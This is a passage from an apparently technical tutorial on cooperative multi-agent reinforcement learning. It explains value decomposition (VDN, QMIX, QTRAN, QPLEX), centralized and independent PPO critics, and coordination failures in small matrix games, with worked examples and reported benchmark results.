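The differences between one agent's utilities are more informative. If going left has a utility 2 points higher than going right, VDN estimates that going left adds 2 points more to the team's return, whatever the teammates do. This ranks the agent's actions based on what it learned under the conditions of training, but we can't tell from the difference alone whether the ranking comes from an encoding of the team objective or from a habit.

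### How QMIX combines the utilities

A sum of the agents' individual values cannot express that two actions are worth more together than separately. Rashid and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step game. In the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two games the team will play in the second. In the safe game, every outcome pays 7. In the other game, each agent chooses A or B, and the team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if only one chooses B, and 8 if both choose B.

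If the team has tried all combinations equally often, the sum that best fits the second game gives the values −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5 instead of 0, 1 and 8. These values rank the outcomes correctly, but the highest, 6.5, is less than the safe game's 7, so agent 1 picks the safe game. When Rashid and colleagues trained VDN, it estimated the best outcome at 6.51 and the team earned 7. QMIX estimated it at 8.00, and the team earned 8.

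QMIX consists of three kinds of networks:

- Each agent has an *agent network* with memory. It receives the agent's current observation and previous action and outputs a utility for each possible action.
- The *mixing network* receives the utilities of the chosen actions and outputs Q_tot.
- *Hypernetworks* receive the full state of the environment and output the weights of the mixing network.

Training uses the same temporal-difference error as VDN, but the gradient passes through the mixing network and reaches each agent multiplied by ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ, so the correction can differ between agents and states. In a StarCraft battle, for example, the mixing network can give more weight to a unit that is holding back the enemy than to one far from the fighting.

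The hypernetworks take the absolute value of the weights they produce, so no weight in the mixing network is negative. This guarantees the condition

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i,

which means that raising an agent's utility never lowers the team estimate. The constant terms of the mixing network, its biases, can be negative.

The state enters only through the hypernetworks because, if it went into the mixing network alongside the utilities, Q_tot could never fall when a state variable rose. But having more enemies nearby, for example, may be good in one situation and bad in another. Through the hypernetworks, an increase in a state variable can raise or lower Q_tot.

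### When separate choices add up to the best joint choice

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave a name to the property that both methods rely on. The *individual-global-max* condition, or IGM, holds if agents that each choose their own highest-scoring action thereby choose the best joint action:

argmax Q(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

Here Q is the value of the joint action a, given all the agents' histories h. Son and colleagues call the task factorizable if such utilities exist for all possible histories.

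Additivity is sufficient for IGM, as shown above, and so is monotonicity, QMIX's condition on its derivatives. If the agents start from any joint action and switch, one after another, to the action with their own highest utility, each switch raises one utility or leaves it unchanged, so Q_tot never falls. Since this holds from any starting point, no joint action has a higher Q_tot than the one the agents end with.

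Neither condition is necessary. Son and colleagues use a game in which two agents each choose among actions A, B and C, once and at the same time:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If each agent gives A a utility of 1 and the other actions 0, both choose A and the team gets 8, so IGM holds. But no monotonic function can turn any set of utilities into this table. Agent 1 does better with A when agent 2 plays A, and better with B when agent 2 plays B, so A and B would each need a higher utility than the other. In general, QMIX cannot represent a value exactly if one agent's best action depends on what another agent is doing at the same moment.

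Rashid and colleagues point out that partial observations may also prevent QMIX from representing a team value that it could represent with full observations. If agent 1 should go left in one situation and right in another but cannot tell them apart, its utilities rank the actions wrongly in one of the two.

VDN and QMIX always satisfy IGM for their own estimate, Q_tot, so the agents' separate choices match those of a single decision-maker that maximizes Q_tot. If the estimate is wrong, the agents will still coordinate, but the joint action they choose may not be the best one for the team.

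### The three-action game

Suppose both agents try their actions at random, so that the algorithm sees all nine combinations equally often. The sum with the smallest squared error gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The average payoff is (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 for action A, −4 for B and C, and −4.44 overall. The estimate for both agents playing A is therefore

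−5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22,

and the estimate for both playing B is −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56. Each agent prefers B or C to A, and the team gets 0 instead of 8.

Son and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and their own method, QTRAN, on this game for 20,000 steps of random exploration. The table compares their results with the calculation.

| | Payoff | Best sum (calculated) | Trained VDN | Trained QMIX | QTRAN's sum of utilities |
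|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −6.22 | −5.42 | −8.08 | 8.00 |
| Only one plays A | −12 | −4.89 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −8.08 | 1.92 to 6.13 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | −3.56 | −3.63 to −3.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.23 |

The trained VDN agents settled on C and B, with an estimate of −3.02. The numbers differ somewhat from the exact fit, but the mistake is the same.

In any one-step game where the agents choose independently of each other, the credit that VDN's best additive fit gives an action equals COMA's advantage for that action, computed with an accurate critic and averaged over the other agents' actions. In the example above, VDN's fit gives action A a credit of −5.33 + 4.44 = −0.89 relative to the overall average. If the agents play at random, COMA gives A an advantage of 8 + 5.33 = +13.33 when the teammate plays A, and −12 + 4 = −8 when it plays B or C. These three advantages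 average (13.33 − 8 − 8)/3 = −0.89. VDN thus assigns counterfactual credit implicitly, without computing a counterfactual, but it gives A a single score, while COMA's credit for A depends on what the teammate did.

This average changes with the teammate's behavior. If the teammate plays A with probability p, then A is worth 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 on average, while B and C are worth −12p. Action A is the better choice only if p is above 3/8. Random exploration gives p = 1/3, which is slightly too low. Once both agents prefer B or C, they play A even less often, and A looks even worse in the data. If both already play A most of the time, the same method keeps them playing A.

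QMIX's result is more surprising, because training ended in a worse fit than the network's restrictions allow. QMIX estimated the four cells it might choose almost perfectly and gave the other five a value near −8, their average payoff, for a total squared error of about 320. A monotonic fit with 8 where both agents play A and −6 everywhere else has an error of 288 and leads to the right choice. So in this game, monotonicity alone did not force QMIX to get the answer wrong.

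*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game to argue that QMIX can fail even with unlimited data and exact optimization. The fit it presents as the best has −12 in the corner and an error of 400, but another monotonic fit has a smaller error. The general argument is still correct, and changing the corner's value from 8 to 4 shows why. The corner is still the best cell, but any monotonic fit that ranks it highest has an error of at least 288, while one that doesn't has an error of 204.8, so minimizing the error leads to the wrong choice.

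An inaccurate fit can still lead to a good choice. Suppose two agents are midway between two free landmarks, and the team receives a reward of 1 if they go to different landmarks and 0 if they go to the same one. The best sum gives every combination a value of 0.5, so neither agent has a reason to prefer either landmark. For these payoffs, Weighted QMIX lists two equally good monotonic fits. Each gives one of the two successful combinations its true value of 1 and the other three combinations 1/3. With either fit, the agents can settle on who goes to which landmark, although the fit undervalues the other successful combination.

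### Loosening the restriction

QTRAN separates the estimate of the team's value from the utilities that guide the agents. One network learns the value of joint actions without any restriction on its form. The utilities still add up to a sum, but this sum only has to identify the best joint action. If ā is the joint action in which every agent picks its own highest utility, QTRAN's training pushes the networks toward two conditions:

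- Q₁ + … + Qₙ + V = Q for the joint action ā;
- Q₁ + … + Qₙ + V ≥ Q for every other joint action.

V is a correction that does not depend on the actions. Together, the conditions guarantee IGM, because for any joint action a

Q(a) ≤ ΣQᵢ(aᵢ) + V ≤ ΣQᵢ(āᵢ) + V = Q(ā).

In the three-action game, QTRAN's utilities led both agents to choose A, but the sum of the utilities can be far from the joint action's value. When agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, the utilities sum to 6.13, but the payoff is −12. The unrestricted network estimated this value correctly, at about −12.

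The second condition covers every joint action, and *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) explains that solving this problem exactly would take too much computation. QTRAN instead adds penalties for violations to its loss function. Rashid and colleagues found that this loss is hard to optimize in practice and that QTRAN performs poorly on SMAC. The second condition is also loose, since it allows bad joint actions to have sums almost as high as that of the best one. Son and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter version, QTRAN-alt, which requires equality for at least one of each agent's actions. Amato cautions that the proofs in the QTRAN paper show only that the method satisfies IGM, not that it can represent every value function for which IGM is possible, as some readers have assumed.

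Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing network but changes how much each error counts. To choose the best joint action, the agents need an accurate value for it, while the values of the others only have to be lower. The idealized version therefore gives errors on the best joint action a weight of 1 and all other errors a smaller weight α. In the modified game where the corner's reward is 4, setting α = 0.25 reduces the error of the correct fit from 288 to 72. The fit that undervalues the corner now has a higher error, 128, so training favors the correct fit.

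Giving extra weight to the best joint action requires finding it first, and value decomposition is meant to avoid that search. One practical version, *optimistic weighting*, gives full weight to every joint action whose value Q_tot underestimates, since any of them might be the best. Rashid and colleagues prove that with a small enough α, both weightings lead to the best joint action in an idealized setting where agents see the full state and the optimization is exact. Q_tot can represent the same functions as in QMIX. The method also needs a second, unrestricted value network, which has to learn accurate targets before the weighting can help.

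A third method, QPLEX, works with *advantages*. An action's advantage is its score minus the agent's best score, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative. QPLEX multiplies each agent's advantage by a positive factor that may depend on the whole joint action, then adds the results to a value for the situation. The joint action in which every advantage is 0 is always the best, so IGM holds. In the three-action game, suppose A has an advantage of 0, B and C have an advantage of −1, and the value of the situation is 8. The total is 8 when both agents play A. A factor of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12 when only one does, and a factor of 4 gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0 when neither does, so QPLEX can represent the game's payoffs exactly.

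However, a method that can represent a table may still fail to learn it. The Weighted QMIX paper tested QPLEX in a game where eight predators hunt prey and the team loses 2 points when a predator attempts a capture alone. QPLEX and QMIX both failed. Rashid and colleagues suggest that QPLEX has difficulty learning certain value functions. Both practical versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN.

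### What the early experiments showed

The original QMIX experiments compared QMIX with VDN and independent Q-learning on six StarCraft II maps, with 20 runs per method. Independent learners never learned to win consistently. VDN learned to concentrate fire on one enemy at a time, and it did as well as QMIX on a map with eight identical marines on each side. QMIX's lead over VDN was largest on maps with different types of units. On two of these, VDN did worse than a hand-written rule that attacks the nearest enemy.

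In one battle with two Stalkers (ranged units) and three Zealots (close-combat units), the QMIX team's Zealots blocked the enemy's while its Stalkers fired from a safe distance. VDN's units ran to the left and attacked whatever came into range. This difference is some evidence that better value estimates allow a better division of labor, although Rashid and colleagues describe the tactics only informally.

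Further experiments removed parts of QMIX to test which ones mattered. Without access to the state, the mixing network did about as well as VDN or slightly better. On maps with mixed units, good performance required both the state and a nonlinear mixing network. Part of QMIX's advantage over VDN therefore came from access to the state during training rather than from the ability to represent more functions.

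Son and colleagues looked for tasks where monotonicity would hurt performance. In their version of the predator game, the team earns 1 point when at least two predators catch a prey and loses P points when only one does. The task resembles the three-action game because approaching the prey is good only if a teammate does the same. With two predators and a large penalty, VDN and QMIX agents cooperated only to a limited extent and mostly tried to avoid penalties. With four predators and P at 1 or 1.5, they learned to run away from the prey. QTRAN did better in all six settings. In the hardest one, however, its basic version never reached a positive score, while QTRAN-alt kept improving.

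These failures depend on how the agents explore. In another of Son and colleagues' tasks, ten agents each choose how much of a resource to use, and the team does best when their total use reaches a certain amount. When exploration gradually declined, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all found the best solution. When exploration was fully random throughout, QTRAN learned much the same policy, but VDN and QMIX did significantly worse. Although more exploration usually makes good behavior easier to discover, here it also filled the data with bad combinations of actions, and VDN and QMIX, being restricted, had to compromise between fitting these and fitting the good ones.

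Weighted QMIX handled this better. On the StarCraft map bane_vs_bane, with 24 agents, it learned to win with either a short or a long period of exploration, while QMIX failed with the long one. On 6h_vs_8z, a good policy required longer exploration, and only Weighted QMIX learned one. But on corridor, only QMIX with long exploration won any battles. Changing the architecture of Weighted QMIX's unrestricted network improved its results there considerably, so that network was at least part of the problem.

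### Interactions among several agents

More recent work has tried to make the mixing network easier to interpret. QMIX can represent some interactions between agents, but its weights do not show which agents interact. An alternative is to give every group of agents its own term, but the number of groups grows exponentially with team size, which also makes exact Shapley values slow to compute.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, propose QCoFr, which combines the utilities through continued fractions:

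1 / (w₁·Q + 1 / (w₂·Q + 1 / (w₃·Q + …)))

Here Q is the list of all agents' utilities, and w₁, w₂, … are lists of learned weights. Expanded as a series, the fraction contains products of utilities, such as Q₁Q₃ or Q₁Q₃Q₄, which represent interactions within a pair or a group of three. A fraction with d levels approximates interactions among up to d agents, and each additional agent adds only one weight per level. QCoFr combines several such fractions, weighting each according to the state and a compressed summary of the agents' memories. The summary is meant to retain what is relevant to the agents' best actions.

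The method matched or beat nine others, including VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and a version of Weighted QMIX, on nearly all the tasks Xu and colleagues tried. These included six SMAC scenarios and three from SMACv2, with five runs each. The effect of depth supports the idea that interactions matter. Two levels did significantly better than one on two SMAC maps, and six levels were best on 6h_vs_8z. More than six reduced performance, possibly because the network fitted accidental patterns. But a one-level version also beat QMIX, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the summary of the agents' memories, so some of the improvement doesn't come from modeling larger groups.

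QCoFr's weights also give a contribution for each agent and group. In a battle of five marines against six, two pairs that were attacking the same enemy received contributions of 3.884 (agents 3 and 4) and 3.339 (agents 3 and 5). Agent 1, which had withdrawn with low health, received 0.552. These numbers match what an observer would see, but Xu and colleagues did not test them by removing an agent and measuring the loss. Retreating can also help the team, since a wounded unit that survives can fight again. The numbers describe how the mixing network computes its estimate, and establishing who helped the team would need further evidence.

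QCoFr's agents, like QMIX's, choose separately according to their own utilities, so modeling interactions during training does not let them interact more flexibly afterwards. Xu and colleagues say that their network satisfies IGM because its layers never output negative numbers. Nonnegative outputs alone would not guarantee IGM, since 1/x falls as x rises, and a higher utility could then lower the estimate. When Xu and colleagues relaxed the IGM constraint on three SMAC maps, results were about the same or slightly better.

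This result raises the question of how much these benchmarks depend on IGM. Without IGM, the actions the agents individually prefer may not form the best joint action, so the team has to search for a good combination while it acts, often using an additional network. This loses some of the simplicity that made value decomposition attractive. VDN and QMIX remain standard baselines, both for QCoFr and in the 2026 experiments by Malenfant and Richards.

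## Critics that see the whole team: MAPPO and independent PPO

COMA's critic estimates the value of every action an agent could have taken. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) uses a simpler critic, which estimates only the return the team can expect from its current situation, and combines it with PPO, a standard single-agent method. Independent PPO (IPPO) works the same way, but its critic receives only one agent's observations at a time. Comparing the two shows how much a team gains from central information during training.

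### How PPO limits an update

Like COMA, PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. It uses each batch of experience for several updates, during which the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. The algorithm tracks this with the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

where a is the action and o the observation. It then maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

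where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with an advantage of +3 had a probability of 0.5. Raising the probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.6, where the ratio is 1.2 and the objective is 3.6. Raising the probability further leaves the objective unchanged. If the advantage is −3 instead, lowering the probability below 0.4 no longer increases the objective. Training can still correct mistakes because the formula takes the minimum. If an earlier update lowered the probability of the action with advantage +3 to 0.35, the objective is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and raising the probability still increases it.

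### MAPPO step by step

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, describe a training loop with these steps:

1. The agents play a batch of episodes. Each agent's policy network, called the actor, receives only that agent's observations.
2. The central critic receives information about the whole team and estimates V(s), the expected return from each situation s.
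3. The algorithm uses the team reward r to compute an error for each time step: δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).
4. It adds up this error and the later ones to get the advantage: Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far the advantage relies on rewards the team actually received rather than on the critic's estimates.
5. It updates the actors with PPO's objective, plus a small bonus for randomness that keeps them exploring, and trains the critic to predict the returns.
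6. It discards the batch and starts again with the new policies.

Steps 3 and 4 don't refer to any particular agent. In the landmark example, the team received −2.7 after a collision. If the critic estimated a return of −29 before that step and −26 after it, then with γ = 1 and λ = 0 the advantage is −2.7 − 26 + 29 = +0.3 for all three agents. Training therefore makes agent 2 more likely to repeat its action, although the team would have scored better without that agent. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write MAPPO's objective this way, with the same joint advantage for every agent.

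MAPPO does not explicitly assign credit among agents. It relies on averaging over many episodes, where the effects of teammates' choices mostly cancel out and an agent's harmful actions have lower average advantages than its useful ones.

In Yu and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, the critic's input also includes the observations of the agent being updated, so advantages can differ between agents. These differences do not measure how much each agent contributed, because every estimate predicts the same team return and none compares the agent's action with its alternatives.

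### Settings that affected the results

Yu and colleagues examined five practical choices that had a large effect on MAPPO's performance.

Value normalization rescales the returns the critic predicts, using their running average and spread. It never hurt training, and it was critical in cooperative navigation, where returns range from below −200 to 0.

Performance also depends on the critic's input. Joining all agents' observations worked poorly on StarCraft maps with many agents because the input became very large. The environment's general state did better, but it lacks details such as which actions an agent can currently take, and results were weaker on difficult maps. Combining this state with the agent's own observations worked well, and removing duplicate information improved results further on a few maps.

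Reusing the same data too many times reduced performance. Yu and colleagues recommend at most 10 epochs, or passes through a batch, for difficult tasks and 15 for easy ones. They also advise against splitting a batch into smaller parts. When they split it into four, MAPPO failed on all the StarCraft maps they selected for this test, while using the whole batch at once gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps.

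They recommend keeping the clipping parameter ε below 0.2. A value of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but led to consistently high final performance. They suspect that weaker clipping and more epochs let the policies change too much between batches, so that each agent has to adapt to teammates whose behavior is shifting quickly. Final performance was also poor when batches were below a certain size, while making them larger than necessary wasted experience.

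### Results on four benchmarks

Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO and IPPO with methods that reuse old experience, including QMIX. Many researchers had expected PPO to need much more experience than these methods. To make the comparison fairer, Yu and colleagues tuned their own version of QMIX with a search as large as the one for PPO.

They trained each method six times on each of 23 StarCraft maps, for up to 10 million steps. The table shows the median percentage of battles won on six of the harder maps.

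| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |

MAPPO and IPPO were within four percentage points of each other on 22 of the 23 maps. However, some results varied widely between runs, such as IPPO's on 6h_vs_8z, which had a standard deviation of 33 points.

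In three multi-particle tasks, with ten runs each, MAPPO did about as well as QMIX, and IPPO ended slightly lower than MAPPO on two of them. In six scenarios from Google Research Football, a simulated soccer game, MAPPO succeeded in 66 to 95 percent of attempts and QMIX in 3 to 16 percent. These scenarios can't be used to compare MAPPO with IPPO, because every agent already observes the full state.

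The clearest evidence for a central critic came from Hanabi, where the critic could also see the player's own cards. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points out of a possible 25 and MAPPO 23.89. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04, compared with 20.75 for IPPO and a published average of 21.28 for VDN.

### When local critics are enough

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, that IPPO could compete with methods that use central information. Their IPPO critic estimates the team's return from one agent's recent observations. The agents train on the team reward and share network weights, so each benefits from the others' experience.

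IPPO did better than QMIX and an early version of MAPPO on three difficult maps. After 10 million steps, IPPO won 80 percent of battles on corridor and 60 percent on 6h_vs_8z, compared with 0 and 9 percent for the early MAPPO. Results on several hard maps also became substantially worse when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their own critics the full state instead of local observations.

A year later, Yu and colleagues' MAPPO won 100 percent of games on corridor and 88 percent on 6h_vs_8z. The win rates of the two versions of MAPPO therefore differed much more than those of MAPPO and IPPO in their experiments.

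Without clipping, IPPO performed poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for its absence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping protects independent learners from some of the instability that arises as their teammates' policies change.

The near-tie implies that agents often do not need central information during training on these tasks. Both methods usually shared weights among agents, however, so the result does not show that agents can learn equally well in complete isolation. A central critic can still help, as it did on 27m_vs_30m and in five-player Hanabi. Tessera and colleagues found that many common scenarios do not require memory, so a critic may have little hidden information to add in them.

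### Why a central critic may not improve coordination

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason for such ties. They compare a central critic that scores joint actions with local critics that each score one agent's actions. Once both kinds are accurate, a local score is the average of the central scores over everything the agent cannot see:

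Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

Here h and a are the histories and actions of all agents, and hᵢ and aᵢ are those of agent i. Since the policy update averages over the same histories and actions, both critics give the same expected gradient.

The Climb Game, a standard test with a single joint choice, shows what this means for coordination:

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
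| **Agent 2: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A central critic can easily learn that the best joint action is for both agents to choose A, which earns the team 11, but the agents' separate updates do not use this information. If agent 2 chooses at random, the updates to agent 1's action A use the values 11, −30 and 0 equally often, which average −6.3. Action C averages 3.7, so agent 1 moves toward C. A local critic learns these averages directly and pushes agent 1 the same way. In 50 runs per method, the agents settled on C with either critic and earned 5 points, while a central controller found the joint action that earns 11.

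A central critic can make updates noisier than a local critic does. Suppose two agents make breakfast, one choosing the food and the other the drink. Cereal with milk is worth 3 points, pickles with vodka 1 point, and the other combinations nothing. If the second agent chooses the drink at random, a local critic always values cereal at 1.5, while a central critic values it at 3 or 0 depending on the drink. The central critic's values also average 1.5, but their variance is 2.25 rather than zero. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with accurate critics, the central critic's gradient has at least as much variance as the local critic's.

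This result does not apply directly to MAPPO, because MAPPO's advantage estimates depend largely on rewards the team actually received, and subtracting a better-informed estimate of the situation's value usually removes noise. Local critics can also be harder to train, because the averages they must learn change whenever a teammate's policy changes. Lyu and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between noisier policy updates with a central critic and less accurate values with local ones.

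Their experiments fit this expectation. The two critics performed similarly in most tasks, including SMAC, but local critics were more reliable in some. In Dec-Tiger, for example, two agents face two doors and both have to open the one without a tiger behind it. Agents with the central critic stopped listening for the tiger and opened a door they had settled on in advance. In another task, two agents had to catch a moving target together, and the central critic fell behind local critics as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 squares.

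### When the critic sees only the state

A critic can also receive the true state without the agents' histories. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove that this can introduce a bias in the policy gradient that even unlimited data would not correct.

Dec-Tiger shows why. The state contains the tiger's position but not what the agents have heard. Listening lowers the team's reward by 2 points and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. The team gets 20 points if both agents open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors.

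Suppose the agents listen twice and then each open the door that seems safer. For this policy, a state-only critic assigns another round of listening a value of −18.175, whatever the agents have heard. But if both have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right door brings 19.93 points on average, so listening once more and then opening it is worth about 18. Because the critic's estimate is the same whether or not the agents have gathered information, they cannot learn from it when to stop listening.

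A critic that receives both the state and the histories avoids this bias because its values average out correctly over the possible states. When those values are accurate, its gradient has at least as much variance as that of a critic based on histories alone. Lyu and colleagues still found that the critic with both inputs generally performed better in practice, since the state makes values easier to learn. They place MAPPO's critic in this category. Yu and colleagues found that the general state alone worked less well on difficult maps, which is consistent with this account, although they attribute the result to missing details about each agent.

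### HAPPO: updating one agent at a time

PPO limits how far each policy moves, but small changes that would each help on their own can still make the team worse when they happen together. In an example by Kuba and colleagues, two agents each choose a number, and the team reward is the product of the two. Suppose their choices average −0.25 and 0.25, and each agent may shift its average by up to 1. Agent 1 should increase its number because agent 2's average is positive, and agent 2 should decrease its number because agent 1's average is negative. Either change alone raises the expected reward from −0.0625 to 0.1875. If both agents change at once, their averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.5625.

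HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimization) therefore updates the agents one after another, in a random order. In the example, agent 1 first moves to 0.75. Agent 2 then accounts for this change and moves up to 1.25, which gives an expected reward of about 0.94.

The agents do not have to play new episodes between these updates. Instead, the algorithm reweights the recorded advantages:

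Mₘ = A × product of π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o) over the agents already updated

Here Mₘ replaces the advantage in PPO's objective for the m-th agent. If agent 1's update raised the probability of its recorded action from 0.5 to 0.6, an advantage of 2 becomes 2 × 0.6/0.5 = 2.4 when agent 2 learns. This reweights the data to reflect agent 1's new behavior. Unlike COMA, it does not compare agent 2's action with a counterfactual.

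Kuba and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this procedure never lowers the team's expected return. If every order of agents has some chance of occurring, the joint policies also approach one or more Nash equilibria. The proof assumes that agents see the full state, that the advantages are exact, and that each update is solved exactly. HAPPO only approximates these conditions with neural networks and clipping.

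Even the ideal guarantee does not ensure the team optimum. In the Climb Game, it would rule out stopping when both agents choose C, since agent 2 can switch to B and raise the reward from 5 to 6. Agent 1 can then also switch to B and raise it to 7. Neither agent can then raise the reward by switching alone, although both choosing A would earn 11.

HAPPO does not require agents to share weights. Kuba and colleagues show how sharing can hurt performance with a game in which the first half of the agents must all choose one action, 0 or 1, and the second half must all choose the other. If all agents follow the same random policy, their best chance of success is 2/2ⁿ, or less than 1 percent for eight agents. Giving each agent an index would solve this.

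HAPPO and MAPPO both reached a 100 percent win rate on three StarCraft maps. HAPPO did better on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots in which separate agents control different body parts, and its lead grew with the number of agents. But the MAPPO and IPPO agents in this comparison shared weights, so HAPPO's lead may come partly from its separate networks rather than from updating the agents in turn.

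### Recent comparisons and the effect of tuning

Later work supports the view that the effects of these settings depend on the task. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested MAPPO on two tasks from each of three benchmarks, with five runs per setting. Sharing weights was critical on SMAC, had a mild effect in the multi-particle tasks and brought no benefit on Multi-Agent MuJoCo. PopArt, a form of value normalization, and the method of adding up errors in step 4 both helped significantly on MuJoCo, but had little or a slightly negative effect on the other two benchmarks. This qualifies Yu and colleagues' finding that value normalization never hurts.

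Independent PPO remains competitive in newer environments. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game between two teams of five agents with different abilities, such as healing teammates or stunning opponents. The strongest trained baseline was a version of IPPO with memory. After 40 million game steps, it lost to all three scripted opponents, but after 250 million it won 579 of 600 games against them on maps it had not trained on.

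Comparisons across method families are harder to interpret because researchers often tune the methods differently. *Coordination Matters* (2026) tuned VDN, QMIX and QTRAN at three problem sizes but ran MAPPO and IPPO with a software library's standard settings, so any lead for value decomposition may come partly from the extra tuning. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared MAPPO and IPPO more fairly by searching the same range of settings for both, with five runs per setting. However, it tuned its VDN variant over a different range, with three runs per setting.

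These studies do not measure how much of the difference between methods comes from tuning. It can be a large share, since in StarCraft, changing only how MAPPO splits its batches could turn success into failure. The results give no reason to expect one family of methods to be best on every task. A lead of a few percentage points means little unless the methods had similar tuning, training time and access to information.

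## Whether learning finds the team's best joint policy

Comparing two methods shows which trained team earns more, but not how far either team is from its optimum. Nobody can calculate that distance for a StarCraft battle. It takes only a few lines of arithmetic when each agent chooses once between two or three actions, so these small games can show where learning stops short of the optimum.

### Optimum and equilibrium

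Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a short proof that every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium when all agents receive the same reward. Let J be the team's expected return and π* a team optimum. Suppose agent i could gain by switching alone to another policy πᵢ′, while its teammates keep their policies π*₋ᵢ. Its gain would also be the team's gain, so

J(πᵢ′, π*₋ᵢ) > J(π*),

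and π* would not have been the optimum.

A Nash equilibrium is not always the team's best joint policy. In Garrido-Merchán's counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team gets 0 if both choose 0, K if both choose 1, and −P if they differ, where K and P are positive. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone lowers the team's reward from 0 to −P. This equilibrium is worth K less than the optimum, and K can be arbitrarily large.

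A bad equilibrium lowers the team's reward only if learning ends there. In this game, agents that begin by exploring at random would probably avoid it. When its teammate picks at random, an agent earns (K − P)/2 on average from action 1 and −P/2 from action 0, so both agents move toward action 1 and the better equilibrium.

### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a game in which early exploration leads agents away from the best joint action. The last column shows agent 1's average reward if agent 2 chooses at random.

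| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 10 | 0 | −100 | −30 |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| **Agent 1: c** | −100 | 0 | 10 | −30 |

The team does best when both agents play a or both play c. Both playing b is a third equilibrium, with a team reward of only 2.

At first, b is the only action with a positive average reward, so both agents start to play it more often, which raises its average further. If agent 2 plays b 90 percent of the time and a and c 5 percent each, agent 1 earns 1.8 on average with b and 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.5 with a. Claus and Boutilier conclude that with a penalty of −100, the agents are almost certain to settle on b and earn 2 instead of 10.

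This problem is called *relative overgeneralization*. An agent judges each action by its average result over whatever its teammate happens to do, so an action that is mediocre whatever the teammate does can look better than one that is excellent when the teammate chooses the right action.

If the penalty is k instead of −100, a does better than b against a random teammate when (10 + k)/3 > 2/3, that is, when k > −8. Claus and Boutilier varied k from −100 to 0 and found that learners became more likely to reach an optimum as k approached 0. Chance also affects the result, because an agent that happens to receive few penalties early on may keep playing a.

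Claus and Boutilier found the same problem with *joint action learners*, which observe their teammate's actions and learn a separate value for each of the nine combinations. Such an agent can learn that a is worth 10 when both play it. But when it chooses an action, it weights these values by how often its teammate has played each action so far, which gives nearly the same averages as an independent learner's. Joint action learners can represent the whole payoff table and still settle on b, so this failure is different from QMIX's inability to represent some payoff tables.

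Having two optima did little by itself to prevent coordination. In a simpler game, the team got 10 if two agents chose matching actions and 0 if they did not. Both kinds of learners soon coordinated, and they reached each of the two solutions in about half of the trials. Small accidental preferences were enough to start a convention, which both agents then reinforced.
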